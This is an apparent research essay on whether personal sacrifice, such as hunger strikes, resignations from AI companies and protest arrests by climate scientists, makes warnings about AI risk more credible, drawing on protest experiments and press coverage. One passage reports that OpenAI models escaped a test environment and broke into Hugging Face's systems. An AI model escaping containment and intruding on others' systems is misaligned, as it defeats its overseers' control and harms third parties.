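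The severity of the act matters too. Huff and Kruszewska's *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs* used an experiment in Poland to compare demonstrations, occupations and bombings. People were less willing to have the government negotiate with organisations that used bombs than with those that demonstrated or occupied buildings. Bombing and occupation can both be called extreme protest, so we may not learn much about any one tactic from a finding about "extreme" tactics in general.

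PsyPost's *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* describes a 2024 study in *npj Climate Action* in which Americans rated the appropriateness of 16 tactics and 16 targets on a seven-point scale. They rated boycotts, marches and sit-ins among the most appropriate tactics. Sit-ins can be very disruptive, so disruption alone does not explain the ratings. Familiarity may be part of the explanation, because Americans have known about sit-ins since the civil rights movement. A fast outside an office is less disruptive than a sit-in, but it is also much less familiar.

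### From blockades to hunger strikes

A hunger striker seems to avoid the first step in the chain that Feinberg and colleagues describe. He stops nobody from getting to work, so observers have less reason to call him immoral. In AJ+'s *Starving for Justice*, the historian Nayan Shah says that hunger strikes "don’t cause material harm to an adversary". But Shah also describes prison hunger strikes as a way of making the state responsible for the striker's self-destruction. Someone who sees a fast outside a company as an attempt to do the same may call it emotional blackmail and immoral.

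Croco, Cunningham and Vincent (2023), in *Protests and persuasion*, come nearest to testing this. They asked American adults about activist groups that used non-violent tactics, including blockades, occupations, hunger strikes and "strategic arrest", in which activists plan to get themselves arrested. Every tactic lowered approval of a group with no party label, compared with a description that didn't mention tactics, so protesters can evidently lose approval even when they don't obstruct anyone.

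The researchers also asked whether a group deserved media attention and an invitation to a congressional hearing, which they treated as signs of legitimacy. Three of the four tactics they tested against the baseline made people more likely to say yes. So a tactic can make a group less popular while making people think Congress should hear it out, and someone warning about AI risk might well accept that trade-off. But people can want a group to get a hearing and still expect not to believe it, so this result doesn't measure credibility any more than approval does.

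Americans rated sit-ins highly in the *npj Climate Action* research, which seems to conflict with the finding here that occupations lowered approval. The results probably differ because the studies made different comparisons. People who rate a list of 16 tactics judge each one against the others, and a sit-in compares well with many of them. Croco and colleagues compared a group that used a tactic with a group that people weren't told had used any such tactic. Some of the fall in approval may therefore reflect a dislike of protest in general. If so, a hunger striker would get less approval than someone who wrote a letter, but not necessarily less than someone who marched.

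Party loyalty also affected approval. Croco and colleagues found that people who were told which party the activists favoured disapproved of groups from the other side, whatever tactic those groups used. This pattern did not appear in the questions about hearings and media attention. If warnings about AI became one party's cause, hunger strikers would probably lose the approval of the other party's voters, but perhaps not their chance of being heard.

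The experiment cannot isolate the effect of sacrifice, because a hunger strike and a blockade also differ in their disruption, their legality and how often Americans see them. No published experiment appears to have varied the size of a protester's sacrifice while keeping the cause, the message and the disruption the same. The claim that an open-ended fast looks more zealous than a short one, for example, rests on argument and on people's reactions to real fasts.

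Research on fundraising suggests that fasting suits some causes better than others. *The Martyrdom Effect* reports an experiment in which a charity event was either a picnic or a fast, and the money went to either starving children or a public park. Most people were willing to join the picnic for either cause, 88 per cent for the park and 85 per cent for the children, but only 44 per cent would fast for the park, compared with 69 per cent for the children. The participants were deciding whether to fast themselves, not judging a protester, but their answers suggest that going hungry makes more sense to people when the cause is hunger. A fast against AI has no such obvious link to its cause, so observers may find it harder to imagine a level-headed person undertaking one.

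Politicians may also respond less to displays of commitment than campaigners hope. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited to vary how worthy, united, numerous and committed the demonstrators appeared. Numbers and unity changed the politicians' views most. The finding about numbers fits Lohmann's account of what leaders learn from crowds. A lone hunger striker shows great commitment but lacks numbers. However, the reports showed ordinary demonstrators, none of whom was risking death.

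### Attention outside the laboratory

James Ozden founded the research organisation Social Change Lab and, according to Waging Nonviolence, has been deeply involved in designing campaigns for the climate group Extinction Rebellion. He objects that experiments like those in *Feinberg et al., 2020* leave out the main advantage of extreme protest, which is publicity. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, whether it is moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, he argues, most people never hear about a moderate protest, so an extreme one may have a larger total effect even if it persuades each viewer less.

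He is surely right about the difference in attention. When Just Stop Oil activists threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022, a video of it got more than 35 million views within days (Aston, 2022, *SoupGate, the radical flank and the politics of good taste*). Few marches get anywhere near that many. Feinberg and colleagues agree, and their "dilemma" is that the acts that attract attention also reduce support.

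Attention can make up for the lost support only if the protest wins over more viewers than it drives away. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2 per cent of them, gaining 200 supporters. If a blockade reaches a million people and persuades only 0.1 per cent, it gains 1,000 supporters and Ozden's argument holds. If it instead drives away 0.1 per cent, it loses 1,000, and reaching more people increases the loss. An experiment that compares only a march with a blockade would find the march more persuasive in both cases, so the result would not show whether the blockade gains or loses supporters.

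To tell them apart, researchers need a control group that hears about no protest. Ozden points out that five of the six experiments lacked one. He does not press the criticism, because movements usually choose between kinds of protest and seldom consider doing nothing. Yet his own argument depends on having a control group, since without one nobody can say whether a larger audience helps. Some later researchers have included one. *By any means necessary* (Mclaren and Walker, 2024), for example, tested reactions to different levels of disruption by supporters of Black Lives Matter.

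The available evidence is mixed. In the anti-Trump experiment, which had a control group, the blockade increased support for Trump, so more publicity would presumably have increased it further. But everyone in America already had a view of Trump, so attention was of little use to his opponents. In Nylund's British experiment, the extreme protest raised concern about climate change more than the peaceful one did. Both groups of participants were equally certain to read about the protest, so this advantage did not depend on extreme protest reaching a larger audience.

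Evidence from real protests avoids forced exposure, because people hear about the protest, or don't, in their ordinary lives. In May 2016 a riot broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters linked to the 15-M movement against austerity. Peace Science Digest reports that a survey already under way showed support for the movement falling by 12 percentage points. The attention the riot drew did not prevent this fall. However, the fall reflects the whole episode, including the eviction and the police response, and a riot is very different from a hunger strike.

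Peaceful protests have done better. *Initial research on social movements & protest*, an overview from Social Change Lab, puts their typical effect on public opinion and voting at about 2 to 5 per cent in natural experiments. These compare places that differ by accident, often because rain kept marchers at home in some of them. *Do protests work?*, a review that grades such research by quality and combines it in a meta-analysis, includes positive results from rainfall studies of Black Lives Matter and Earth Day. These results include the effect of publicity, as Ozden would want, but they mostly concern large protests that required little sacrifice from each person.

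The longer-term effects of protest may support his argument. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* describes a case study of protests by the group Animal Rising in which initial damage to public attitudes seemed to fade. Attitudes towards animals could improve in the following months, while media coverage, donations and sign-ups increased. People may forget their irritation with protesters sooner than they forget the issue. An experiment that measures opinions a few minutes after participants read an article would miss this recovery.

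Ozden's own organisation, Social Change Lab, ran an experiment with 4,757 people for *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, and found that blockades of KFC drive-throughs were among the less effective types of protest. The researchers warn that such negative effects could compound when protests are frequent. They chose participants with above-average concern for animals, and think a representative sample would have reacted worse. Ozden wrote in 2024, in a post listed on his newsletter *Understanding Social Change*, that grassroots campaigns should focus more on winning than on being bold.

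For warnings about AI, the value of extra attention depends on who gives the warning. Jacob Coxon's posts about resigning from Anthropic reached a vast audience without a hunger strike. An insider with something newsworthy to say gains little extra publicity from a hunger strike and risks a good reputation. Unknown campaigners have less reputation to lose and may have no other way to get into the news, so Ozden's argument applies much better to them.

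## AI researchers who resigned and warned

Resignation is the mildest sacrifice that AI insiders commonly make to give a warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at leading AI companies since 2023. In the worked example, resigning made a warner more credible, but real departures have had mixed receptions. Journalists came to use Daniel Kokotajlo as a source, mocked Mrinank Sharma, and treated Jacob Coxon both ways in the same week.

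### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo trained in philosophy and joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022. He quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, arrives. He said he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would become more careful as AGI approached but had gradually lost trust in its leaders, a complaint people in any industry make about employers in much the same words.

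OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign an agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that it banned them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he guessed that his shares made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take equity from people who declined to sign, so he may not have had to give up the shares he was willing to lose.

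He wrote online that his family was "doing fine" and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. This open doubt makes it hard to portray him as a zealot. He mainly wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a bit.

Kokotajlo's refusal also helped to expose how far OpenAI would go to prevent criticism, since he stood to lose a fortune for keeping his right to criticise the company. Like the civil rights protesters who went to jail over a lunch counter, he was giving evidence about his own treatment. Piper could confirm it by reading the agreement, without relying on Kokotajlo's judgement. But the agreement was evidence only of how OpenAI treated its staff, not of whether AGI would be dangerous.

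The press treated him as a witness. Fortune (2024) interviewed him that August for a report on the safety researchers leaving OpenAI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its scenario for how AI might develop. Forecasting keeps him in the field, but it requires more trust from his audience. They could believe his account of OpenAI because the documents supported it, but no documents can yet confirm his forecasts.

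### Sharma's letter

Sharma had a stronger technical record in AI safety than Kokotajlo. He joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from the team's formation in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists Sharma's work on why chatbots flatter their users, on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

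Sharma, Anthropic's safeguards lead, left on 9 February 2026 and posted a long letter to colleagues on X the same day, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He thought humanity was approaching a point where its wisdom would have to grow as fast as its power. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that he also cited pressures within the organisation. His letter drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, included four footnotes and ended with a poem. He planned to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "courageous speech".

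Sharma gave up a senior job at Anthropic, which had a reported valuation of $350 billion. He probably kept some shares, because he had worked there for two and a half years and, according to Coxon, employees' shares start to vest after six months.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called his resignation letter one of the "wackiest" its readers would ever see and dwelt on a footnote about "CosmoErotic Humanism". Business Today (2026) described the letter as cryptic and deeply philosophical. Elliott reported for the British radio station LBC that an AI safety boss had quit his job to write poetry. Hawley took him more seriously, describing him as a top safety researcher with a stark warning. The jokes were about the footnotes and the poetry rather than how much he had given up.

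The poetry degree makes more sense to someone who has read the letter. If the problem is that wisdom lags behind technology, studying poetry is at least an attempt to address it. But anyone who saw only the headlines learned that a man thought the world was in danger and had left a team working on part of that danger so that he could write poetry. That reader might doubt his sincerity as well as his judgement. An overwrought departure can therefore weaken the impression of sincerity that resigning should have given.

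### Coxon's thread

Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that he accused OpenAI of not grasping the scale of the risk, and Anthropic of understanding it but joining the race anyway because it wanted to be first. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary.

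Coxon spoke plainly, though not always calmly. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* reported that he compared AI development to *Terminator* in a television interview. He was careful in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. He probably would have left out the first point if he had only wanted to cause alarm.

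The same interview shows that Coxon gave up less than the headline about him surrendering his equity might suggest. He left Anthropic after four months, and his first shares would not have vested until November, two months later. He still had shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked property he already owned.

Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reported. Their support made Coxon a credible source on what AI researchers fear, but the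 researchers could all be wrong about the danger itself.

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a House Democrat quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) wanted Congress to act urgently. The speaker of New York City Council asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of large AI companies at a 5 October hearing on AI safeguards (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026), though the invitation does not show that the council believed him.

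### What the critics attacked

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and people mostly use the word as an insult. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting". He replied that the word was "kind of insane", because the companies' chief executives had said similar things in public. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported the exchange and suggested reading his warning aloud by a campfire with a torch under one's chin.

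Critics were using the label "doomer" well before Coxon resigned, and not only for people who leave AI companies. Roytburg (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot. Because this dispute already exists, a researcher who resigns and warns of extinction can be called a doomer without having sacrificed anything.

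Some of Coxon's critics wanted evidence. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or examples of negligence for regulators to act on. Lorenz called his thread "vagueposting", though he had written it plainly. PC Gamer had used nearly the same word for Sharma's letter. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

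Krietzberg was right about that, but Forlini overstated the case a little, because Coxon did cite a specific incident. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The public already knew about the break-in, though, so Coxon's inside position added little. Publishing internal documents would have answered his critics better, and could also have exposed him to legal action. They were in effect asking him to take a bigger risk, but unlike a hunger strike, which is also risky, it would have produced evidence.

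A Daily Wire commentary attacked Coxon's motives, calling the episode an "op" and pointing to his age, his short time at Anthropic and the OpenAI shares he might still hold. It also noted that Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was among the first to repost Coxon's thread, and that the project's main funder had advised an Anthropic investor on grants to the project. Kokotajlo had been ready to lose most of his family's wealth to keep his independence, but this evidently did not shield his group from suspicion about its funding.

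The same commentator saw the support of Coxon's colleagues as a further reason for suspicion, since Anthropic might welcome regulation that hurt its rivals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post either as a blunder or as deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. People who already suspect a company of staging a warning will not become less suspicious when more of its employees repeat it. Despite this distrust, The Daily Wire's commentary accepted much of the warning and urged the government to take the dangers seriously.

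Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejected the conspiracy theory. He considered it normal that Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive and had probably told sympathetic groups in advance. He thought Coxon was sincere and well-intentioned. But he thought the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing, and that people at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

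Lambert came close to calling the companies a cult, though he mostly declined to blame individuals. His main technical objection was to the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an ever-increasing speed. He expects human bottlenecks and the uneven abilities of AI models to slow this. He conceded the main point in the researchers' favour, that they have repeatedly been right about how capable AI would become. Listeners should trust former employees more than outsiders if working at an AI company mainly teaches people about AI, but if it mainly teaches them to share their colleagues' assumptions, resigning doesn't remove those assumptions. Lambert accepted that Coxon was sincere but doubted his judgement, as people do with a zealot, though he blamed Coxon's former workplaces rather than the sacrifice.

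### Whether the size of the sacrifice made the difference

None of these critics argued that the warners must be unbalanced to give up so much. When they mentioned the sacrifice, they either credited the warner for it or thought it too small. Forlini praised Coxon for leaving without his Anthropic shares, while the Daily Wire suspected him because he might have kept his OpenAI shares. Giving those up too would probably have made him more credible, so these resignations had not reached the point where further sacrifice backfires.

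The size of a sacrifice does not reliably predict how people receive the warning. Few people warning about AI have more authority than Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up relatively little when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, since he was 75 and had already had a distinguished career. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first two days. Coxon's thread reached far more people than either, although he had given up only shares he did not yet own.

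Kokotajlo was probably better received mainly because his claim about the exit agreement could be checked, he used plain language and he kept working on the subject. Sharma's letter made no specific accusation, and he announced that he was leaving the field for poetry. Coxon falls between the two. He wrote plainly and made a claim that colleagues could confirm, but he had no documents. Gizmodo reported that he was considering independent commentary, or a job with an auditor or other outside body that checks AI companies.

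Three cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Kokotajlo made the most specific claim, but he also took the largest known financial risk, so either could explain why journalists trusted him. The men also differed in seniority and resigned at different times. Lichtenberg notes that opposition to data centres became a majority view only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. By September, when Coxon resigned, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought rapid data centre construction was a bad idea, and the Hugging Face break-in had made rogue AI easier to imagine. Coxon attributed the response mainly to timing.

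Lichtenberg also cites the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, which makes them more likely to repeat it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's audience may therefore have believed him partly because it was so large. A better test of sacrifice would compare people with similar backgrounds who gave up very different amounts, such as these three and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who went on hunger strike in 2025.

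No poll or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people trust former AI company employees more when they have given up more. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll, published after Coxon resigned, in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The poll measured belief in the danger, which many of them may have held before they had heard of him. In a Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), US adults who were asked who should decide how advanced AI develops put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies building it. A researcher who leaves an AI company for an independent institute may therefore gain some trust from the move itself, regardless of how much money they give up.

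## Climate scientists who risked arrest

Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon gave up money or jobs, but none of them broke the law to make a point. Some climate scientists have broken the law and let the police arrest them, partly to prove that they mean what they say. Their experience is the closest parallel to the AI warners' that researchers have tested. Several teams have measured what the public thinks of experts who protest.

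### Kalmus and Abramoff

On 6 April 2022, Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, two other scientists and an engineer blockaded a JPMorgan Chase branch in Los Angeles because the bank finances fossil fuels. They chained themselves to the building, and after several hours the bank closed for the day and called the police. LAist reported that officers gave the four a chance to leave and that they declined. "We're not joking, we're not lying, we're not exaggerating," Kalmus said. He offered his willingness to risk arrest as proof, which is the signalling argument in its simplest form. KCRW reported that more than 1,200 scientists in 26 countries protested that day.

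A video of Kalmus's speech outside the bank drew about 700,000 page views, according to *Scientists under arrest*, a *Nature* feature that Heins reposted. Kalmus stresses that his views are his own and not NASA's, but journalists mentioned NASA anyway. The headline on an interview by Freedman (2022), *‘It’s critical the message makes it to the mainstream’*, identified him as a NASA climate scientist and called the protest "tearful". The police arrested him for trespassing, and he kept his job.

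Rose Abramoff, who studied carbon emissions from soil at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lost her job. She had chained herself to a White House gate and to a fence at Charlotte's airport. WUNC's *For her climate protests (and arrests), a scientist loses her job* (2023) reported that police had arrested her three times, most recently in November 2022 alongside Kalmus. In December the two walked on stage at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the main professional body for Earth scientists, and unfurled a banner reading "Out of the lab & into the streets". Someone tore it from their hands within about half a minute. The audience applauded and cheered, according to a letter to the AGU from the Office of Senator Markey (2023).

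The AGU expelled both scientists from the meeting, withdrew the research they had presented and opened a misconduct inquiry, as Abramoff recounted in *I’m a scientist who spoke up about climate change*. Oak Ridge dismissed her on 3 January 2023. Its officials had decided that the banner protest broke the laboratory's code, according to the Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist*. Accounts differ on how they learned of the protest. Abramoff said that the AGU had sent complaints to both employers, but Common Dreams cited a source who implied that the AGU had not contacted Oak Ridge.

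Abramoff kept working at the laboratory after three arrests but lost the job over a half-minute protest on a stage. Kalmus took part in the same protest and was still at NASA's laboratory later that month. How much a scientist loses by protesting evidently depends a good deal on the employer, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to how reckless the protester was.

Many colleagues took her side. The Carleton Climate Commons, a Canadian university group, noted that 2,385 Earth scientists signed a letter to the AGU, amid complaints that the punishment was disproportionate. Abramoff told her story in The New York Times and on CNN and the BBC. A year later, she and Kalmus returned to the AGU's annual meeting as invited panellists, before an audience of more than 200.

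In Biggs's terms, Kalmus made a voluntary sacrifice at the bank, whereas Abramoff's dismissal was closer to unequal harm, since a powerful institution punished someone who had hurt nobody. The dismissal gave sympathisers a culprit to be angry with. An AI company that sacked a researcher for holding up a banner would risk the same reaction. But the people who signed the letter were Earth scientists who didn't need persuading about the climate, so their anger is weak evidence of how the episode looked to anyone else.

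### Impartiality and alarm

Climate scientists disagree about whether such protests are wise. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 of them. Some feared advocacy would compromise their impartiality and invite accusations of bias or abuse of authority. Others thought they had a duty to warn the public, and even that doing so would defend science's credibility.

The argument for scientists staying out of protests is that laypeople accept a scientist's finding because they assume she would have reported the opposite if the data had supported it. Once she has gone to jail for a cause, they may wonder whether she still would, which puts her judgement in question. Scientists who never protested may also lose credibility if the public concludes that the whole field has taken sides.

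The opposing case is that calm behaviour contradicts an alarming message. If a scientist announces a planetary emergency and then returns to her usual work, people may reasonably infer that it isn't urgent. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry argue in *Actions speak louder than words* (2024) that speaking out is no longer enough and that scientists must act. Stuart Capstick and colleagues addressed the worry about impartiality in a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change*. According to Common Dreams (2022), they replied that the separation of science from politics rests on "historical precedent" and asked how well such inherited norms serve people in an emergency.

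There is some evidence that an expert's own conduct matters. In experiments by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, a climate scientist with a large personal carbon footprint lost a great deal of credibility. Such a scientist acts against their own warning. But going to work as usual isn't hypocritical in the same way, and nobody needs to be arrested to reduce their carbon footprint.

The two arguments are compatible, because an arrest could make a scientist look both more sincere and less impartial, as in the worked example. The dispute would then be about which effect is larger.

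### Advocacy without law-breaking

The experiment that defenders of outspoken scientists cite most often involved no protest. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) gave American adults (1,235 of them, according to IFLScience) a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station. In the mildest version of the post, he reported that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others, he weighed up several policies, called for action in general, or argued for a specific measure such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

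In most versions, neither Wilson's credibility nor that of scientists in general fell noticeably, as a co-author explained in The Conversation. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly. The researchers suspected that people objected to the policy rather than to a scientist recommending one. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

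These results do not extend to arrests. As Eos pointed out, Kotcher's team did not test rallies or civil disobedience. Participants also rated even Wilson's strongest posts as more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but cautioned against treating them as a "green light" to say or do anything.

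Later work on advocacy is mostly reassuring too. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 Dutch adults a text in which a scientist discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. He either kept to the facts or told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because they thought him more sensitive and caring. But his advantage was smaller among readers who were less worried about climate change, and the least worried tended to find him less credible than the neutral scientist. His advocacy also didn't make readers more inclined to replace their own tiles.

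Van Sebille and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and others, in which advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Researchers who ask only about trust can therefore miss the loss of perceived objectivity.

### Experiments with arrested scientists

Three research teams have asked people about scientists who break the law. In the earliest experiment, by Ronald Friedman (2024), American college students read a news article about climate change weakening the world's winds. When the article mentioned that the scientist had been jailed, or at least taken into police custody, for protesting, the students became more worried. They did not find the scientist significantly less credible. The students leaned left and already supported environmental action, so the experiment shows how a friendly audience reacts.

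Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used a much larger and more varied sample of 2,856 Americans. Everyone read a news report about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest, in others he took part in it, and in the rest he did not appear. The researchers then asked separately about trust in Fraser, trust in environmental scientists and support for more drilling.

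They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the data were 38 times more probable if Fraser's involvement made no difference than if it did. For trust in Fraser, the factor favouring no difference between endorsing and taking part was only 1.85, which is close to no evidence either way. If anything, people trusted him slightly more when he took part. Trust also did not differ clearly between the march and the blockade.

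His involvement didn't increase opposition to drilling either. Dablander and colleagues had predicted that opposition would be strongest when the scientist took part, weaker when he only endorsed the protest and weakest when he was absent. The data were 44 times more probable if his role had no effect. As in the activist's dilemma experiments, people supported the protesters less when they broke the law, and a scientist's involvement did not make up for it.

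Participants may have overlooked Fraser, which would have limited any harm or good he did. Asked to summarise the article, only 29 per cent of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest.

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) made the scientist prominent and got a different result. In their first experiment, 491 Americans each read profiles of two scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave talks and interviews as a "neutral expert". Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists about equally.

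The team preregistered the second experiment, which had 636 participants from a nationally representative panel. One scientist organised street protests and had recently been arrested with a group trying to block freight trains. The other taught, organised lectures and answered questions. The table gives the average ratings. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

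| What participants rated | Teaching scientist | Arrested scientist | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrity, including honesty and sincerity (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 1.75 | 2.49 | 0.52 |
| Concern for the environment (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 5.96 | 0.19 |
| Credibility of the scientist's findings (0 to 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
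| Trust in scientists in the same field (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |
| Own intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | 0.23 |

The loss of perceived expertise is what we would expect from the impartiality argument, though an arrest has no bearing on how much someone knows. The ratings for integrity and concern are more surprising. Participants thought that a scientist who had been arrested for the environment cared about it slightly less than one who gave lectures. This contradicts the assumption in the worked example that a sacrifice always makes the warner look more sincere.

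One possible reason is that hardly anyone doubted the teaching scientist's concern, so an arrest could do little to make a scientist seem more concerned. People who disapprove of someone may also rate them lower on every question. And on the hypocrisy scale, participants rated whether the scientist was "pretending to be something they are not", which people who think scientists should be neutral could see as true of a scientist who is also an activist.

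The comparison also favoured the teaching scientist, whose profile mentioned "evidence-based information" and a readiness to answer anyone's questions openly, both of which suggest good judgement. The arrested scientist's profile mentioned neither and urged people to take "drastic action". Some of the gap may therefore reflect approval of openness rather than disapproval of the arrest. Everyone also read both profiles, which made the contrast hard to miss. And because the arrest came together with a blockade, these figures don't show how much of the disapproval was for the sacrifice and how much was for stopping the trains.

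Thürmer and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier ones because the earlier experiments had no scientist who stayed out of activism. That explanation fits Dablander's experiment well, since Fraser took a side in both versions, by either joining the protest or endorsing it. It is less convincing for Friedman's experiment, because Thürmer and colleagues themselves mention a version in which the scientist only taught. The students' politics may better explain Friedman's results.

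### Which audiences the arrest puts off

For Americans as a whole, the experiments better support the scientists who worry about impartiality. The public trusts a scientist known for protesting and getting arrested less than a colleague who sticks to research and teaching, and it also trusts the arrested scientist's field slightly less. The loss is limited, since people still rated the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, well above the midpoint. It also seems to come largely from taking a side in public, because Dablander and colleagues found no clear further loss when a scientist joined a protest rather than only endorsing it.

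The loss varied by audience. Among participants in Thürmer's second experiment who did not consider themselves activists, the arrest lowered the credibility of the scientist's findings from 7.79 to 5.98. Among self-described activists, credibility fell only from 8.88 to 8.10, and trust in the field hardly changed. The loss was also smaller among people on the left and those who already trusted science. Likewise, after the March for Science, a series of rallies in 2017, liberals' attitudes to scientists improved while conservatives' got worse. However, Dablander and colleagues found no sign that a scientist's involvement affected Republicans and Democrats differently, so the political divide is less certain than the one between activists and everyone else.

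The evidence that an arrest conveys urgency comes from Friedman's students. The effect on belief is real, and campaigners who mainly want to rouse their own side could fairly rely on it. In the broader samples, support for drilling did not change and people's intention to act fell slightly.

Still, nobody has properly tested the claim that calm behaviour undermines an alarming message. The teaching scientist in Thürmer's experiment made no alarming forecast that calm behaviour could have undermined. In a fair test, both scientists would predict catastrophe, and participants would then learn that one of them had carried on as normal.

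### From climate science to AI

Nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause of global warming, so someone who thinks an arrested scientist has lost her sense of proportion can ignore her and still accept the science from her colleagues. AI researchers have no such consensus behind a warning of catastrophe, so more depends on how sound each researcher's judgement seems. A drop in perceived expertise as large as the one Thürmer and colleagues measured would therefore harm an AI researcher's case more than a climate scientist's.

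Consensus also affects how people explain the arrest. If two climate scientists agree about the danger and only one blocks a railway, they probably differ in courage or temperament. Two AI researchers who work on the same models may disagree about the danger, so if only one blocks a door, the likely explanation is that only that one expects a disaster. An observer can't tell from the arrest which researcher has read the evidence correctly, and may well side with the one who seems less agitated.

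In other respects, AI researchers have less to lose. The climate scientists in these experiments started with excellent reputations and no obvious financial interest, whereas researchers at AI companies are already suspected of hyping their employer's product. An arrest outside the employer's own offices would be hard to mistake for promotion, so it could make them seem more sincere, a gain the climate scientists had no room to make. Resigning would achieve much the same without an arrest.

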